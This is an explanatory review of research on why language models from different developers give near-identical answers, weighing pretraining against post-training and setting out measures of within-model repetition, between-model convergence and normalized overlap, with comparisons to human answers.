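# Why language models from different developers give similar answers: shared pretraining data or post-training

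## The question and the stages of training

Large language models are programs that learn to continue text. Chatbots built on them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, often give the same answer to a question that has many good answers. Researchers call this homogeneity, convergence or mode collapse. The companies train their models separately, but they all start with web text. Researchers disagree about whether the similarity comes from that text or from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

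In a small example from the forum post *What’s up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all gave the same joke when asked for a funny one: scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. The joke is older than ChatGPT, and *Toward a Quantum Theory of Humor* (2017) lists a version of it. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT in early 2023, using ten wordings of the request. The atoms joke was the fourth most common, appearing 119 times, while the most common, about an award-winning scarecrow, appeared 140 times. Twenty-five jokes made up about 90% of the collection, and all 25 already existed on the web.

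So the jokes probably come from web text. But the web holds far more than 25 jokes, and a program that repeated them as often as they appear on web pages should rarely produce the same one three times in a row. The agreement in the forum post was also oddly narrow. When the author asked each model for five more jokes, only one joke appeared on two of the lists. One request per model is a tiny test, but larger tests also find agreement. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) told 105 models to "pick a word" and got "serendipity" 46% of the time.

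### How a model is made

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. Developers assemble a very large, mostly web-derived corpus and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token actually comes next. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the quantity to minimise as a sum over positions in the text:

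−Σ log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

The pretraining objective does not reward helpful answers, so a model that has only been pretrained may continue the prompt "Tell me a funny joke" with a joke, a second request, or the rest of a forum thread.

Many developers then add a mid-training phase. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) defines it as an intermediate phase that mixes general web text with more specialised material: code, mathematics, and text already formatted as instructions and responses. It is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. The model produced by pretraining and mid-training is the base model. Because of mid-training, its training data may include a good deal of assistant-style text before post-training begins to make it an assistant.

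Everything after pretraining is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT trains the model on pairs of example requests and answers, written by people or other language models. The objective is the same as in pretraining, except that only the answer's tokens count toward it. The datasets are often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus. With so few examples, as Klypa and Cherednichenko note, this objective pushes the model toward the particular responses in the data and away from other plausible ones. After SFT, the model reliably answers requests.

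A model may already tell the atoms joke after SFT. Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned a base model, Mistral-12B, on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and demonstrations, and asked it ten times for a funny joke. Three replies were the atoms joke, and four were about a chicken going to a séance. They used no preference training, so SFT can be enough to bring out the repetition. We can't tell from these ten replies whether the model learned the jokes from Alpaca or already tended to produce them before fine-tuning.

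Preference optimization uses several answers to the same request, with a judgment from people or a model about which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict those judgments, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on the ranked answers, without a second model. Some developers finish with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

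In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) follow two open model families from the Allen Institute for AI, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, through SFT, DPO and then RLVR. Other developers vary the order or leave steps out. Below, "tuned model" means a model that has been through some or all of post-training.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. A separate procedure draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The person running the model can alter the draw by setting the temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. Values below 1 shift probability toward the most probable tokens, and at T = 0 the procedure always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. A second setting,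 top-p, discards the least probable tokens and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Temperature never changes the order of the tokens from most to least likely, but it can change how much more likely one is than another. Suppose a model can tell 96 jokes and, to keep things simple, draws a whole joke at once. One joke has a probability of 5% and the other 95 have 1% each. At T = 1 the most likely joke turns up about once in twenty requests, and a user would hardly notice that it is more common than the others. Its share rises to 21% at T = 0.5 and 87% at T = 0.25.

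Low temperature settings on companies' chatbots don't seem to be enough to explain the similarity. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. The answers still fell into two visible clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The result is less certain for hosted models, because a provider can ignore the temperature setting. When Parikh requested temperature 0, the answers on 47 of the 105 routes stayed as varied as before, including those of every Claude model and of every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Researchers do control the setting for open models, which they run on their own machines.

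### Three accounts of the agreement

On the pretraining account, models converge because they learned the same preferred answers from shared pretraining data. Every large developer trains on much the same web text, so each model learns the same most likely reply to a request for a joke. On this account, post-training adds little beyond the habit of replying. The account doesn't require the shared answer to be the most common word or joke on the web. That claim would be hard to defend, since Parikh found that the models' most frequent answer was also the most common word among the candidates in only 14 of 96 categories. Pretraining teaches a model which text is likely to follow other text, so a joke can be fairly rare overall and still be the standard reply to "tell me a joke".

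On the post-training account, base models inherit the variety of the web, and post-training then narrows it toward the same answers because developers use similar tuning data, teacher models and preference signals. Commenters under *What’s up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* suggest informally that raters everywhere may reward the same inoffensive joke, and that developers train on one another's outputs and on the same public datasets. One points to models from other companies that identify themselves as OpenAI's. These are guesses, but each describes how separate companies could end up with the same answer even if no answer was clearly the most common on the web.

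Another guess on the same page is that published chats in which a model tells the atoms joke enter the next web corpus, and new models learn from them that this is how an assistant replies. This guess is harder to classify because the joke would reach the new models through pretraining, but the preference for it might have come from an older model's post-training.

In the amplification account, both phases are necessary. Pretraining supplies a shared ranking of answers, perhaps with only a slight lead for the first, and post-training moves probability toward the answers that already ranked high without changing their order, much as lowering the temperature does. Fortier and colleagues come close to this account when they conclude that convergence can be "revealed and amplified, but not introduced" by SFT data. The account can explain why web text looks so much more varied than chatbot output,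 even though the answers chatbots give most often are still web material. The part about the web is an inference, however, because Fortier and colleagues did not analyse any pretraining corpus.

### What "originates in" means

If agreement originates in pretraining, models would agree less if their pretraining data were different and everything else stayed the same. The cleanest test is a two-by-two experiment in which pairs of models have the same or different pretraining data and the same or different post-training. The experiment measures how often an answer from one model matches an answer from the other.

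| Pretraining data | Post-training | Pretraining account | Post-training account | Amplification account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | High agreement | High agreement | High agreement |
| Same | Different | High | Low | High, if both recipes sharpen |
| Different | Same | Low | High | Low, though each model repeats itself |
| Different | Different | Low | Low | Low, though each model repeats itself |

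Only the two middle rows can distinguish the post-training account from its rivals. No row clearly separates the pretraining account from the amplification account, so the experiment also needs base models. If the pretraining account is right, two base models that have been prompted to answer should agree about as much as their tuned versions. If the amplification account is right, the base models should have the same most likely answers but seldom both give them.

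Here, training data or post-training counts as different only if it teaches a model different things. Two random samples of the English web would teach the same favourite answers even if they had no documents in common, so they count as the same data. Likewise, two companies that independently hire raters with the same taste do not count as having post-trained their models differently.

Two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, v3-0324 and v3.2, come close to the case in the second row. They share a pretrained base but had different training afterwards. Parikh found that their most frequent answers differ in 40 of 96 categories, which is a lot for two models with a common base. Most of the difference seems to come from how widely v3.2's answers vary, since the gap between the two models' conformity scores narrows at temperature 0. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training,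 because v3.2 also went through continued training before its new reinforcement learning.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, varied both the pretrained model and the instruction data, though for a different kind of behaviour. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds for each combination. They then scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when the same odds are given as a survival rate rather than a mortality rate. Models should show similar biases when they share the cause of those biases, whether that is the pretrained model or the instruction data.

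The models grouped more by pretrained model than by instruction data, though the groups were loose. The silhouette score, which measures how well the models fit into their groups and has a maximum of 1, was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. Itzhak and colleagues saw the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned.

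I would be careful about carrying this over to jokes and metaphors.

The study measured bias scores rather than open-ended answers, and its only post-training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pretraining data, so the label "pretraining" covers both differences.

Even a perfect two-by-two experiment might not yield a statement such as "70% of the agreement comes from pretraining". The 96 jokes show why. Let two models each have a favourite at 5% and let T = 0.25 stand in for post-training that sharpens. The chance that one joke from each model coincides is then:

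| | No sharpening | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Different favourites | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Same favourite | 1.2% | 75% |

From the top left corner, giving the models the same favourite first raises agreement by 0.2 percentage points, and sharpening then adds 74. If sharpening comes first, it lowers agreement slightly, and the shared favourite then adds 75 points. The shared favourite therefore accounts for almost none of the increase or all of it, depending on which change comes first, and nothing in the data favours either order. An analyst can average the two results, but that is only a convention. Percentage shares have a clear meaning only when each cause adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, which is not the case under the amplification account.

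Nobody outside the large companies can run the experiment on their models. Jiang and colleagues write that the exact causes of the similarity they measured "remain unclear due to proprietary training details". Klypa and Cherednichenko describe the development of the Llama-3, Phi-4 and Qwen-3 families as largely opaque, even though their weights can be downloaded. Pretraining the same model on several corpora would test the pretraining account directly, but Itzhak and colleagues dismiss this as too costly. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the few families, mainly OLMo and Tülu 3, whose developers publish their data and a checkpoint after each stage. Researchers extend this evidence to commercial chatbots, as Parikh puts it, "by analogy".

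## Similarity within one model and similarity between models

When researchers report that language models give similar answers, they may mean that one model repeats itself or that different models give similar answers to each other. Experiments often find both, but either can occur without the other. Only similarity between models has to be explained by something the developers have in common.

### Measuring repetition and convergence

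Take one prompt and two models, A and B. Let k(x, y) be a number for how alike two answers x and y are. Two kinds of average then describe the models:

- Within-model repetition, W_A, is the expected value of k for two independent answers from A, each from a fresh conversation. W_B is the same quantity for B.
- Between-model convergence, B_AB, is the expected value of k for one answer from A and one from B.

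The simplest k is exact match, which equals 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ. If A gives answer i with probability p_i and B gives it with probability q_i, then

W_A = Σ p_i²,  W_B = Σ q_i²,  B_AB = Σ p_i q_i

and each average is the probability that two answers match. Suppose that A, asked to name a tree, says "oak" 80% of the time and "maple" 20%, while B says each half the time. Two answers from A match with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, two from B with probability 0.50, and one from each with probability 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50.

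Exact match suits one-word answers. Parikh uses it after removing capitals and punctuation and merging plurals with singulars. It is nearly useless for paragraphs, which seldom match word for word even when they make the same point. For longer answers, researchers often use an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The measure k is then the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If every vector has length 1, and m_A and m_B are the average vectors of the two models' answers, then

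W_A = |m_A|²,  W_B = |m_B|²,  B_AB = m_A · m_B

A model that repeats itself has an average vector of length close to 1, because vectors that point the same way don't cancel.

However, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports a median cosine of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that expressed different ideas in reply to the same prompt. Similar topic, length and tone are enough to give such answers a high cosine, so a cosine of 0.7 does not mean 70% agreement.

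Estimates of W will also be slightly too high if they include pairs that match an answer with itself. Fifty answers from one model form 2,450 pairs of different answers, counting each pair in both orders, and pairing each answer with itself adds 50 perfect matches. A model that never repeated itself would then score 0.02 on exact match instead of 0.

### Average convergence cannot exceed average repetition

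Exact match and cosine are both positive semidefinite. This means that for any answers x_1, x_2, … and any real numbers c_1, c_2, …, the sum of c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) over all i and j is never negative. Setting c_i = p_i − q_i and multiplying out gives

Σ Σ (p_i − q_i)(p_j − q_j) k(x_i, x_j) = W_A + W_B − 2·B_AB ≥ 0

The products of two p's add up to W_A, the products of two q's add up to W_B, and the mixed products subtract B_AB twice. Therefore

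B_AB ≤ (W_A + W_B) / 2

For exact match, W_A + W_B − 2·B_AB is the sum of the squared differences p_i − q_i, which is 0.18 for the two models naming trees. It is zero only when each answer has the same probability in both models. For cosine, it is the squared distance between m_A and m_B.

The inequality holds for every pair of models and every prompt, so average convergence across any group of models and prompts is at most average repetition. Estimates from small samples can violate it slightly by chance. Similarity scores from a human or language model judge can violate it by more, because they may not be positive semidefinite.

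Schaeffer and colleagues reach an equivalent result with a method from ecology. They define diversity as average dissimilarity (1 − cosine similarity) and show that the diversity of all models' pooled answers equals the average diversity within a model plus a term for the distance between models. That term is an average of squared distances, so it can't be negative.

Researchers asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors on 12 topics, 50 times each. Diversity was 0.191 within a single model and 0.341 when the models' answers were pooled. Those figures imply an average cosine similarity of about 0.81 between two answers from the same model and about 0.65 between answers from different models.

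### Is convergence stronger than repetition?

The abstract of *Artificial Hivemind* reports repetition within models "and more so" homogeneity between them, which Parikh later summarised as "a stronger inter-model homogeneity". But average similarity over the same models and prompts can't be higher between models than within them, and the paper's own results show that it is lower. In the full results of Jiang and colleagues, responses from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o have an average similarity of 88.2% with each other, and those from DeepSeek-V3 have 86.3%. The similarity between the two models is 81.4%.

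Jiang and colleagues also make a weaker claim, that similarity between models is "sometimes" higher than similarity within one, and this is possible. Suppose model A tells one joke half the time and 50 other jokes 1% of the time each, while model B always tells A's most common joke. Two answers from A match with probability 0.255, but an answer from A matches an answer from B with probability 0.5. The inequality still holds because two answers from B always match, which raises the average within-model probability to 0.63.

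The evidence for the weaker claim comes from the most similar answers rather than from averages. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and selected the 50 most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. This is good evidence that some answers from different models are nearly interchangeable, but it doesn't show that a typical answer is closer to another model's answers than to its own model's.

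The stronger wording makes more sense as a judgement about what is surprising. Some repetition is expected within one model because its answers come from the same probabilities. Models from two companies are trained separately, so a similarity of 81% between them is more surprising than 88% within one model.

### Losing variety without converging

Under exact match, repetition and convergence can vary almost independently below the limit that the inequality sets. The last column of the table gives normalized overlap, which is convergence divided by the models' repetition.

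| Two models that | W_A and W_B | B_AB | Normalized overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give one answer each, but different ones | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread evenly over the same hundred answers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Always give the same single answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread evenly over a hundred answers each, with none in common | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two models each give the same answer every time, but one model's answer differs from the other's. Both have lost all their variety, yet they never agree. Two identical models that spread their responses evenly over a hundred answers agree only 1% of the time, and a user who asked both would probably notice no similarity.

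A loss of variety within each model doesn't by itself explain convergence between models. Suppose two models start out spread evenly over the same hundred jokes, and training then fixes each of them on one joke, chosen at random and independently of the other model. Repetition rises from 0.01 to 1, but the chance that both models end up with the same joke is still one in a hundred, so average convergence over many such pairs stays at 0.01. If some jokes start out more likely than others, expected convergence still stays at Σ p_i q_i, where p_i and q_i are the two models' original probabilities of telling joke i, provided each model's chance of being fixed on a joke equals its original probability of telling it.

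Models can become more similar to each other only if something steers them to the same joke. According to the amplification account, that influence comes from pretraining, while according to the post-training account, it comes from the later training.

In real models, too, how much a model's answers vary does not determine how often they match other models' answers. When asked for a cheese and a fruit, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" and "mango" in all eight of Parikh's runs. Most models said "cheddar" and "apple", so it rarely matched them despite its consistency. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra also answered "mango" all eight times, so the two models agreed completely on that prompt without giving the usual answer.

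WizardLM-2 has the opposite pattern. At a requested temperature of 1, its answers varied widely and were among the least typical of the 105 models that Parikh tested. At temperature 0, where each model gives only its most probable answer, its answers were the most typical. Its most probable answers were the common ones, but at temperature 1 it often gave others instead.

### Normalized overlap

A comparison of B_AB across pairs of models mixes two things: how much each model repeats itself, and whether the models favour the same answers. To separate them, divide convergence by the geometric mean of the two models' repetition:

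N_AB = B_AB / √(W_A · W_B)

This is the normalized overlap, N_AB. It is at most 1 because, by the same property as before with c_i = p_i/√W_A − q_i/√W_B, the sum becomes 2 − 2·N_AB, which can't be negative. Under exact match, a normalized overlap of 1 means both models give each answer with the same probability, and 0 means they have no answer in common. The two models naming trees have a normalized overlap of 0.50/√(0.68 × 0.50), or about 0.86.

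Rearranged, the definition splits convergence into two factors:

B_AB = N_AB × √(W_A · W_B)

A loss of variety raises the second factor, which raises the highest level that convergence could reach. Whether convergence reaches that level depends on the overlap. Pretraining and post-training could each change both factors, so the formula does not assign either factor to a phase of training.

Normalized overlap corrects for repetition, but it is still an imperfect measure of shared preferences. It gives more weight to frequent answers, so sharpening can change it. In the earlier example of 96 jokes, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 leaves normalized overlap at 1 if the two models share a favourite, but reduces it from 0.87 to almost zero if their favourites differ. To find out whether models learned the same favourite before sharpening, researchers also have to compare the base models'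 highest-ranked answers.

A high overlap is easier to reach with cosine similarity. The figures from Schaeffer and colleagues give an average normalized overlap of about 0.80. But if two models each repeated one sentence, and the two sentences expressed different ideas but were as close as a typical pair of different ideas, the models would still score about 0.7. Formatting can also lower the score. When asked for a metaphor about time, Gemini 3.1 Pro listed several metaphors in 86% of its replies, while the five OpenAI models never did. A list that begins with "time is a river" has a different embedding from a single sentence saying the same thing, so cosine similarity can understate how similar two models' ideas are.

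Even so, the correction can change how a result is interpreted. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked each model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, diversity within models rose. Diversity in the pool also rose, from 0.341 to 0.443, which lowers the average cosine between different models from about 0.65 to about 0.55. Most of this drop in convergence came from each model varying its own answers more, though the drop alone would suggest that the models had moved apart. Normalized overlap did not fall. The average vectors of the 15 models pointed in directions at least as close to each other as before, although two other measures of the spread between models rose modestly.

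### What comparisons of base and tuned models measure

Most studies that compare base models with tuned ones measure repetition within a model, by sampling one model many times before and after post-training and comparing the variety of its answers. According to Parikh's literature review, for example, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduces output diversity, and Karouzos and colleagues traced where models lose diversity during post-training. These results show that post-training makes greater similarity between models possible, but a model that has become more repetitive may have settled on an answer that no other model gives.

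A direct test of similarity between models needs at least two models, or one model and a fixed set of answers from others. Parikh used the second method on openly released checkpoints, sampling each one 20 times on 96 prompts. He recorded the entropy of each checkpoint's answers, which rises with variety, and the share that matched the most common answer among the 105 models. That share is the exact-match convergence between the checkpoint and an imaginary model that always gives the most common answer.

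Similarity within one model and similarity between models mostly rose or fell together, but not at every step. When Tülu 3 8B went from supervised fine-tuning to DPO, its entropy fell from 2.93 to 2.88, meaning its answers became slightly more repetitive. Its share of common answers also fell, from 22% to 19%, meaning it gave fewer of the answers that other models give. Both changes are small and may be noise.

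## How much models from different developers agree

Three chatbots could tell the same joke by coincidence, so researchers have put many questions to many models to measure how common such agreement is. Some compare embeddings of whole answers, and others count exact matches between one-word answers.

### Comparing whole answers

Jiang and colleagues took their queries from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used GPT-4o to find 26,070 queries with more than one good answer, such as requests for a May the 4th joke or a tip for managing coworkers, and chose 100 of them for the main experiment. Three people judged whether each of the 100 was open-ended, and a majority said yes for 89.

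More than 70 models then answered each query 50 times. For the 25 models that the paper covers in detail, the average cosine similarity between two models' answers to the same query ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models produced an identical nine-word motto for a self-help page, though this is less surprising because Alibaba makes both.

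The full results include pairs of models from the same developer and from different developers. The table below gives the similarity of six pairs and their normalized overlap, which corrects for repetition. The overlap values are approximate because they come from averages over all 100 queries.

| Pair of models | Developers | Average similarity | Normalized overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) and GPT-4o (August 2024) | Same | 82.2% | 0.94 |
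| GPT-4o (November 2024) and DeepSeek-V3 | Different | 81.4% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) and Llama 3.1 405B | Different | 76.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Different | 75.1% | 0.85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 | Different | 76.0% | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus | Same | 75.8% | 0.86 |

DeepSeek-V3 was almost as close to GPT-4o as an earlier version of GPT-4o was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no closer to Anthropic's own Claude 3 Opus than to DeepSeek-V3. Models from the same company are therefore not always more similar than models from different companies.

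Jiang and colleagues also noticed that OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's hosted Qwen models tended to be closer than others to models outside their own families. They suggest that developers in different regions may share data pipelines, or that the models may be contaminated by synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote, but they don't test either explanation. They also leave open whether the similarity comes from pretraining data, alignment training, memorization or generalization. They tested only tuned models, so the experiment could not separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. They list a test of base models as future work.

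### How similar are answers with different ideas?

A similarity of 0.8 looks high next to 0.1 or 0.2 because the low figure comes from pairs of unrelated texts, such as a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen in the atmosphere. Any two sensible answers to the same question would be more similar than that, even if two people had written them.

For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Their data, shared by Jiang and colleagues, were answers from 43 open-weight models. They separated the ideas in two ways. For 50 prompts, they grouped the answers by their embeddings and compared answers from different groups. For 15 prompts, they had Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each prompt and assign each answer to one core idea.

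With the first method, 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a cosine similarity above 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues emphasise. With the second, 20% did. Cosine similarity was only a modest guide to whether two answers shared an idea. A pair that shared an idea had a higher similarity than a pair that didn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Jiang and colleagues report that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8, which is 1.9 times the 32% and 3.1 times the 20%. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude from these ratios that the convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared.

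However, the 61.2% measures repetition within a model, so the two- to threefold excess does not measure agreement between developers. Jiang and colleagues compared each model's answers with one another, using min-p sampling, a method meant to increase variety. The figure also seems to count prompts whose average similarity exceeds 0.8, rather than individual pairs of answers. An equivalent figure for different models would probably be lower, because average similarity is lower between models than within them.

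The lowest between-model average, 0.71, is about the same as the median similarity between different ideas, so it provides no evidence that those two models share ideas. The highest, 0.82, is about 0.1 above that median, which suggests some shared ideas. This comparison is rough and can't show how much the models share, because the two sets of numbers come from models and prompts that only partly overlap.

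Schaeffer and colleagues raise a similar problem with the finding that the 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight models. All 50 would come from one model if the models had nothing in common, and from about 22 of the 25 models if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Eight is between one and 22, but nobody knows what number to expect from 25 writers who think independently.

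### The river of time

The two clusters of metaphors about time were also partly an effect of how Jiang and colleagues plotted them. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, and the plot showed only the two directions in which the answers varied most. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the plot with the 43 open-weight models, those two directions accounted for about 18% of the variation.

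To avoid embeddings, they had Claude Fable 5 read 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models and 2,150 from the 43 older ones, and record what each answer compared time to.

| Time compared to | 15 mostly newer models | 43 older models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaving or a tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because some answers offer several metaphors. Of the newer models' 617 answers with only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and no other image appeared in more than 5.2%.

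So the answers consist of one dominant image and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues think the rare images matter for remedies, since a different prompt might bring them out. But their correction also strengthens the evidence that the models agree. Each model gave 50 answers, so a few repetitive models could not have produced such high shares for the river. At least 13 of the 15 newer models and at least 39 of the 43 older ones must have used it.

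Metaphors for time were more alike than those for most other topics, however. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked the newer models for metaphors on 11 other topics and labelled the main idea in samples of 100 answers. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change, but only 24% of those about hope and 23% of those about nature. The median across the 12 topics was about a third.

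People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same prompts, we can't tell whether models favour this metaphor more than people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use any.

### One-word answers

Parikh avoids the problem of interpreting cosines by asking models for a single word. He gave 96 prompts, nearly all of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", to 105 models from more than twenty developers. Each model received each prompt eight times, always in a new conversation with no other instructions and at a requested temperature of 1. This produced 78,348 usable answers.

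In some categories, agreement was nearly complete. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "rose" 92% for flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer took at least 80% of the total. The top answer took 58% in the median category, and some categories had no clear favourite. "Honesty", the most common virtue, got only 23%. When the prompt was to pick a word, "serendipity" got 372 of 816 answers and "apple" came second with 44.

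These are shares of a pool that contains eight answers from most models, so they mix repetition with convergence. It is still possible to work out a minimum for convergence. Suppose M models give equally many answers, and let r be the average share of a model's answers that match the pool's top answer. Let r_m be that share for model m. If we pick two different models at random and take one answer from each, the probability that both give the top answer is

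(M²r² − Σ r_m²) / (M(M − 1))

No r_m can exceed 1, so the sum of the squares is at most Mr. The probability is therefore at least

r(Mr − 1) / (M − 1)

Two different models match at least 90% of the time for "oak" (r = 0.95, M = 105), about 20% of the time for "serendipity", and 33% of the time for a category at the median. Any matches on other answers would add to these percentages.

Parikh also gives each model a conformity score, based on how surprising its answers would be to someone who knew only the other models' answers. For an answer a, the surprisal in bits is

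s(a) = −log₂[(n + 1) / (N + V)]

Here n is the number of times other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers from other models, and V is the number of distinct answers in the category. Adding 1 keeps the surprisal finite when no other model gave the answer. A surprisal of 1 bit means about half of the other models' answers matched this one, and each further bit halves that share.

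A model's score is its average surprisal over all its answers. The most typical model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 1.00, while the least typical, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 5.30. Models from Chinese developers averaged 1.59, almost the same as the average of 1.54 for models from the large American developers. Models that enthusiasts had tuned to play characters or adopt unusual styles averaged 2.50.

The panel includes 16 GPT models, so models from the same family could have inflated the agreement. To check, Parikh scored each model again without the other models from its family in the comparison group, and the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.993). The agreement was not due to small models either, since the top answer's average share was 64% among the 87 models from major developers and 56% among the other 18.

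Models from the same family are more likely to share uncommon answers. For 56 of the 93 models with a relative in the panel, the model with the most similar uncommon answers was a relative. Parikh would have expected about 43 if relatives gave uncommon answers at similar rates but didn't tend to give the same ones.

Models often agree on the second choice as well. When a model named an inventor other than Edison, it named Tesla 95% of the time. When it named a condiment other than ketchup, it named mustard 91% of the time. In an earlier round with 44 models, Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, and 44% of the answers were "durian". An explanation that covers only the most common answer would not account for this agreement.

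The instruction to reply with one word might have forced models towards the most obvious answer, so Parikh repeated the questions without it and took the first answer that each reply settled on. "Oak" got 95% with free replies and 94% with one-word replies, and "apple" got 84% and 83%. Names were an exception. The top painter was Picasso in one-word replies, but in free replies it was Vincent van Gogh, whose name is harder to fit into one word.

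Some of the agreement also depends on how companies run their models. Many recent models can write out reasoning before they answer, and Parikh could switch this off for 25 of them. Their average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning. Twenty-two of the 25 gave more conventional answers with the default settings.

### Do people agree as much?

The models' agreement on "oak" would need no special explanation if people agreed just as often. Parikh compared the models with norms that Van Overschelde and colleagues collected from American undergraduates around 2004. The norms record how many people gave each word as their first response to a category, and they share 20 categories with the prompts given to the models.

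The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the categories. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first responses. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's. Models also rarely gave some answers that were common among people. "Orange" was the first fruit named by 14% of the students, but it made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers. Countries were one of the exceptions, with 66% of the students naming the United States while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

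The students listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used each student's first, whereas the models were asked for one word. Wording also matters, since "diamond" was 30% of the models' answers when the prompt asked for a gemstone but 88% when it asked for a precious stone. For the six categories where the wording differed from the norms, Parikh used the students' wording, but only with the earlier group of 44 models. The 20 categories also tend to have an obvious typical member, so 69% overstates how much models agree across all 96.

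Each person contributes one answer and most models contribute eight, but this doesn't bias the comparison much, because drawing one answer at random from each model would give the same expected share of "oak" as the pool. Parikh ran a stricter check on 14 categories, counting only each model's most frequent answer. The top answer then accounted for 75% of the models' answers, compared with 34% of people's. This check makes models look somewhat more uniform than single random answers would, because it removes the variation within each model.

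Models and people had the same top answer in only 5 of those 14 categories, but 92% of the models' votes went to words that at least one person had given.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people on three creativity tests. They tested seven models, each from a different developer, and 102 people recruited online. In the Alternative Uses Test, respondents list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they start with a word and produce a chain of up to 20 words, each being whatever comes to mind after the last. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

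The researchers turned each participant's answers to a prompt into one embedding, then measured the distance between participants as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. A higher average distance means more varied answers.

| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses Test | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
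| Divergent Association Task | 0.665 | 0.819 |

All the distances are between different models or between different people, so repetition within one model doesn't affect them. People and models answered the same prompts, which provides the human baseline that *Artificial Hivemind* lacks. On the Alternative Uses Test, the models' lists resembled one another, although each looked about as original as a person's. The average model scored 0.711 on an automatic measure of originality, and the average person scored 0.696.

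Shared style could still explain some of the difference. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers to the Alternative Uses Test, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which reduced the gap from 0.279 to 0.142. Format may therefore have caused about half of the original gap, although removing the longer answers also removed some of the ideas.

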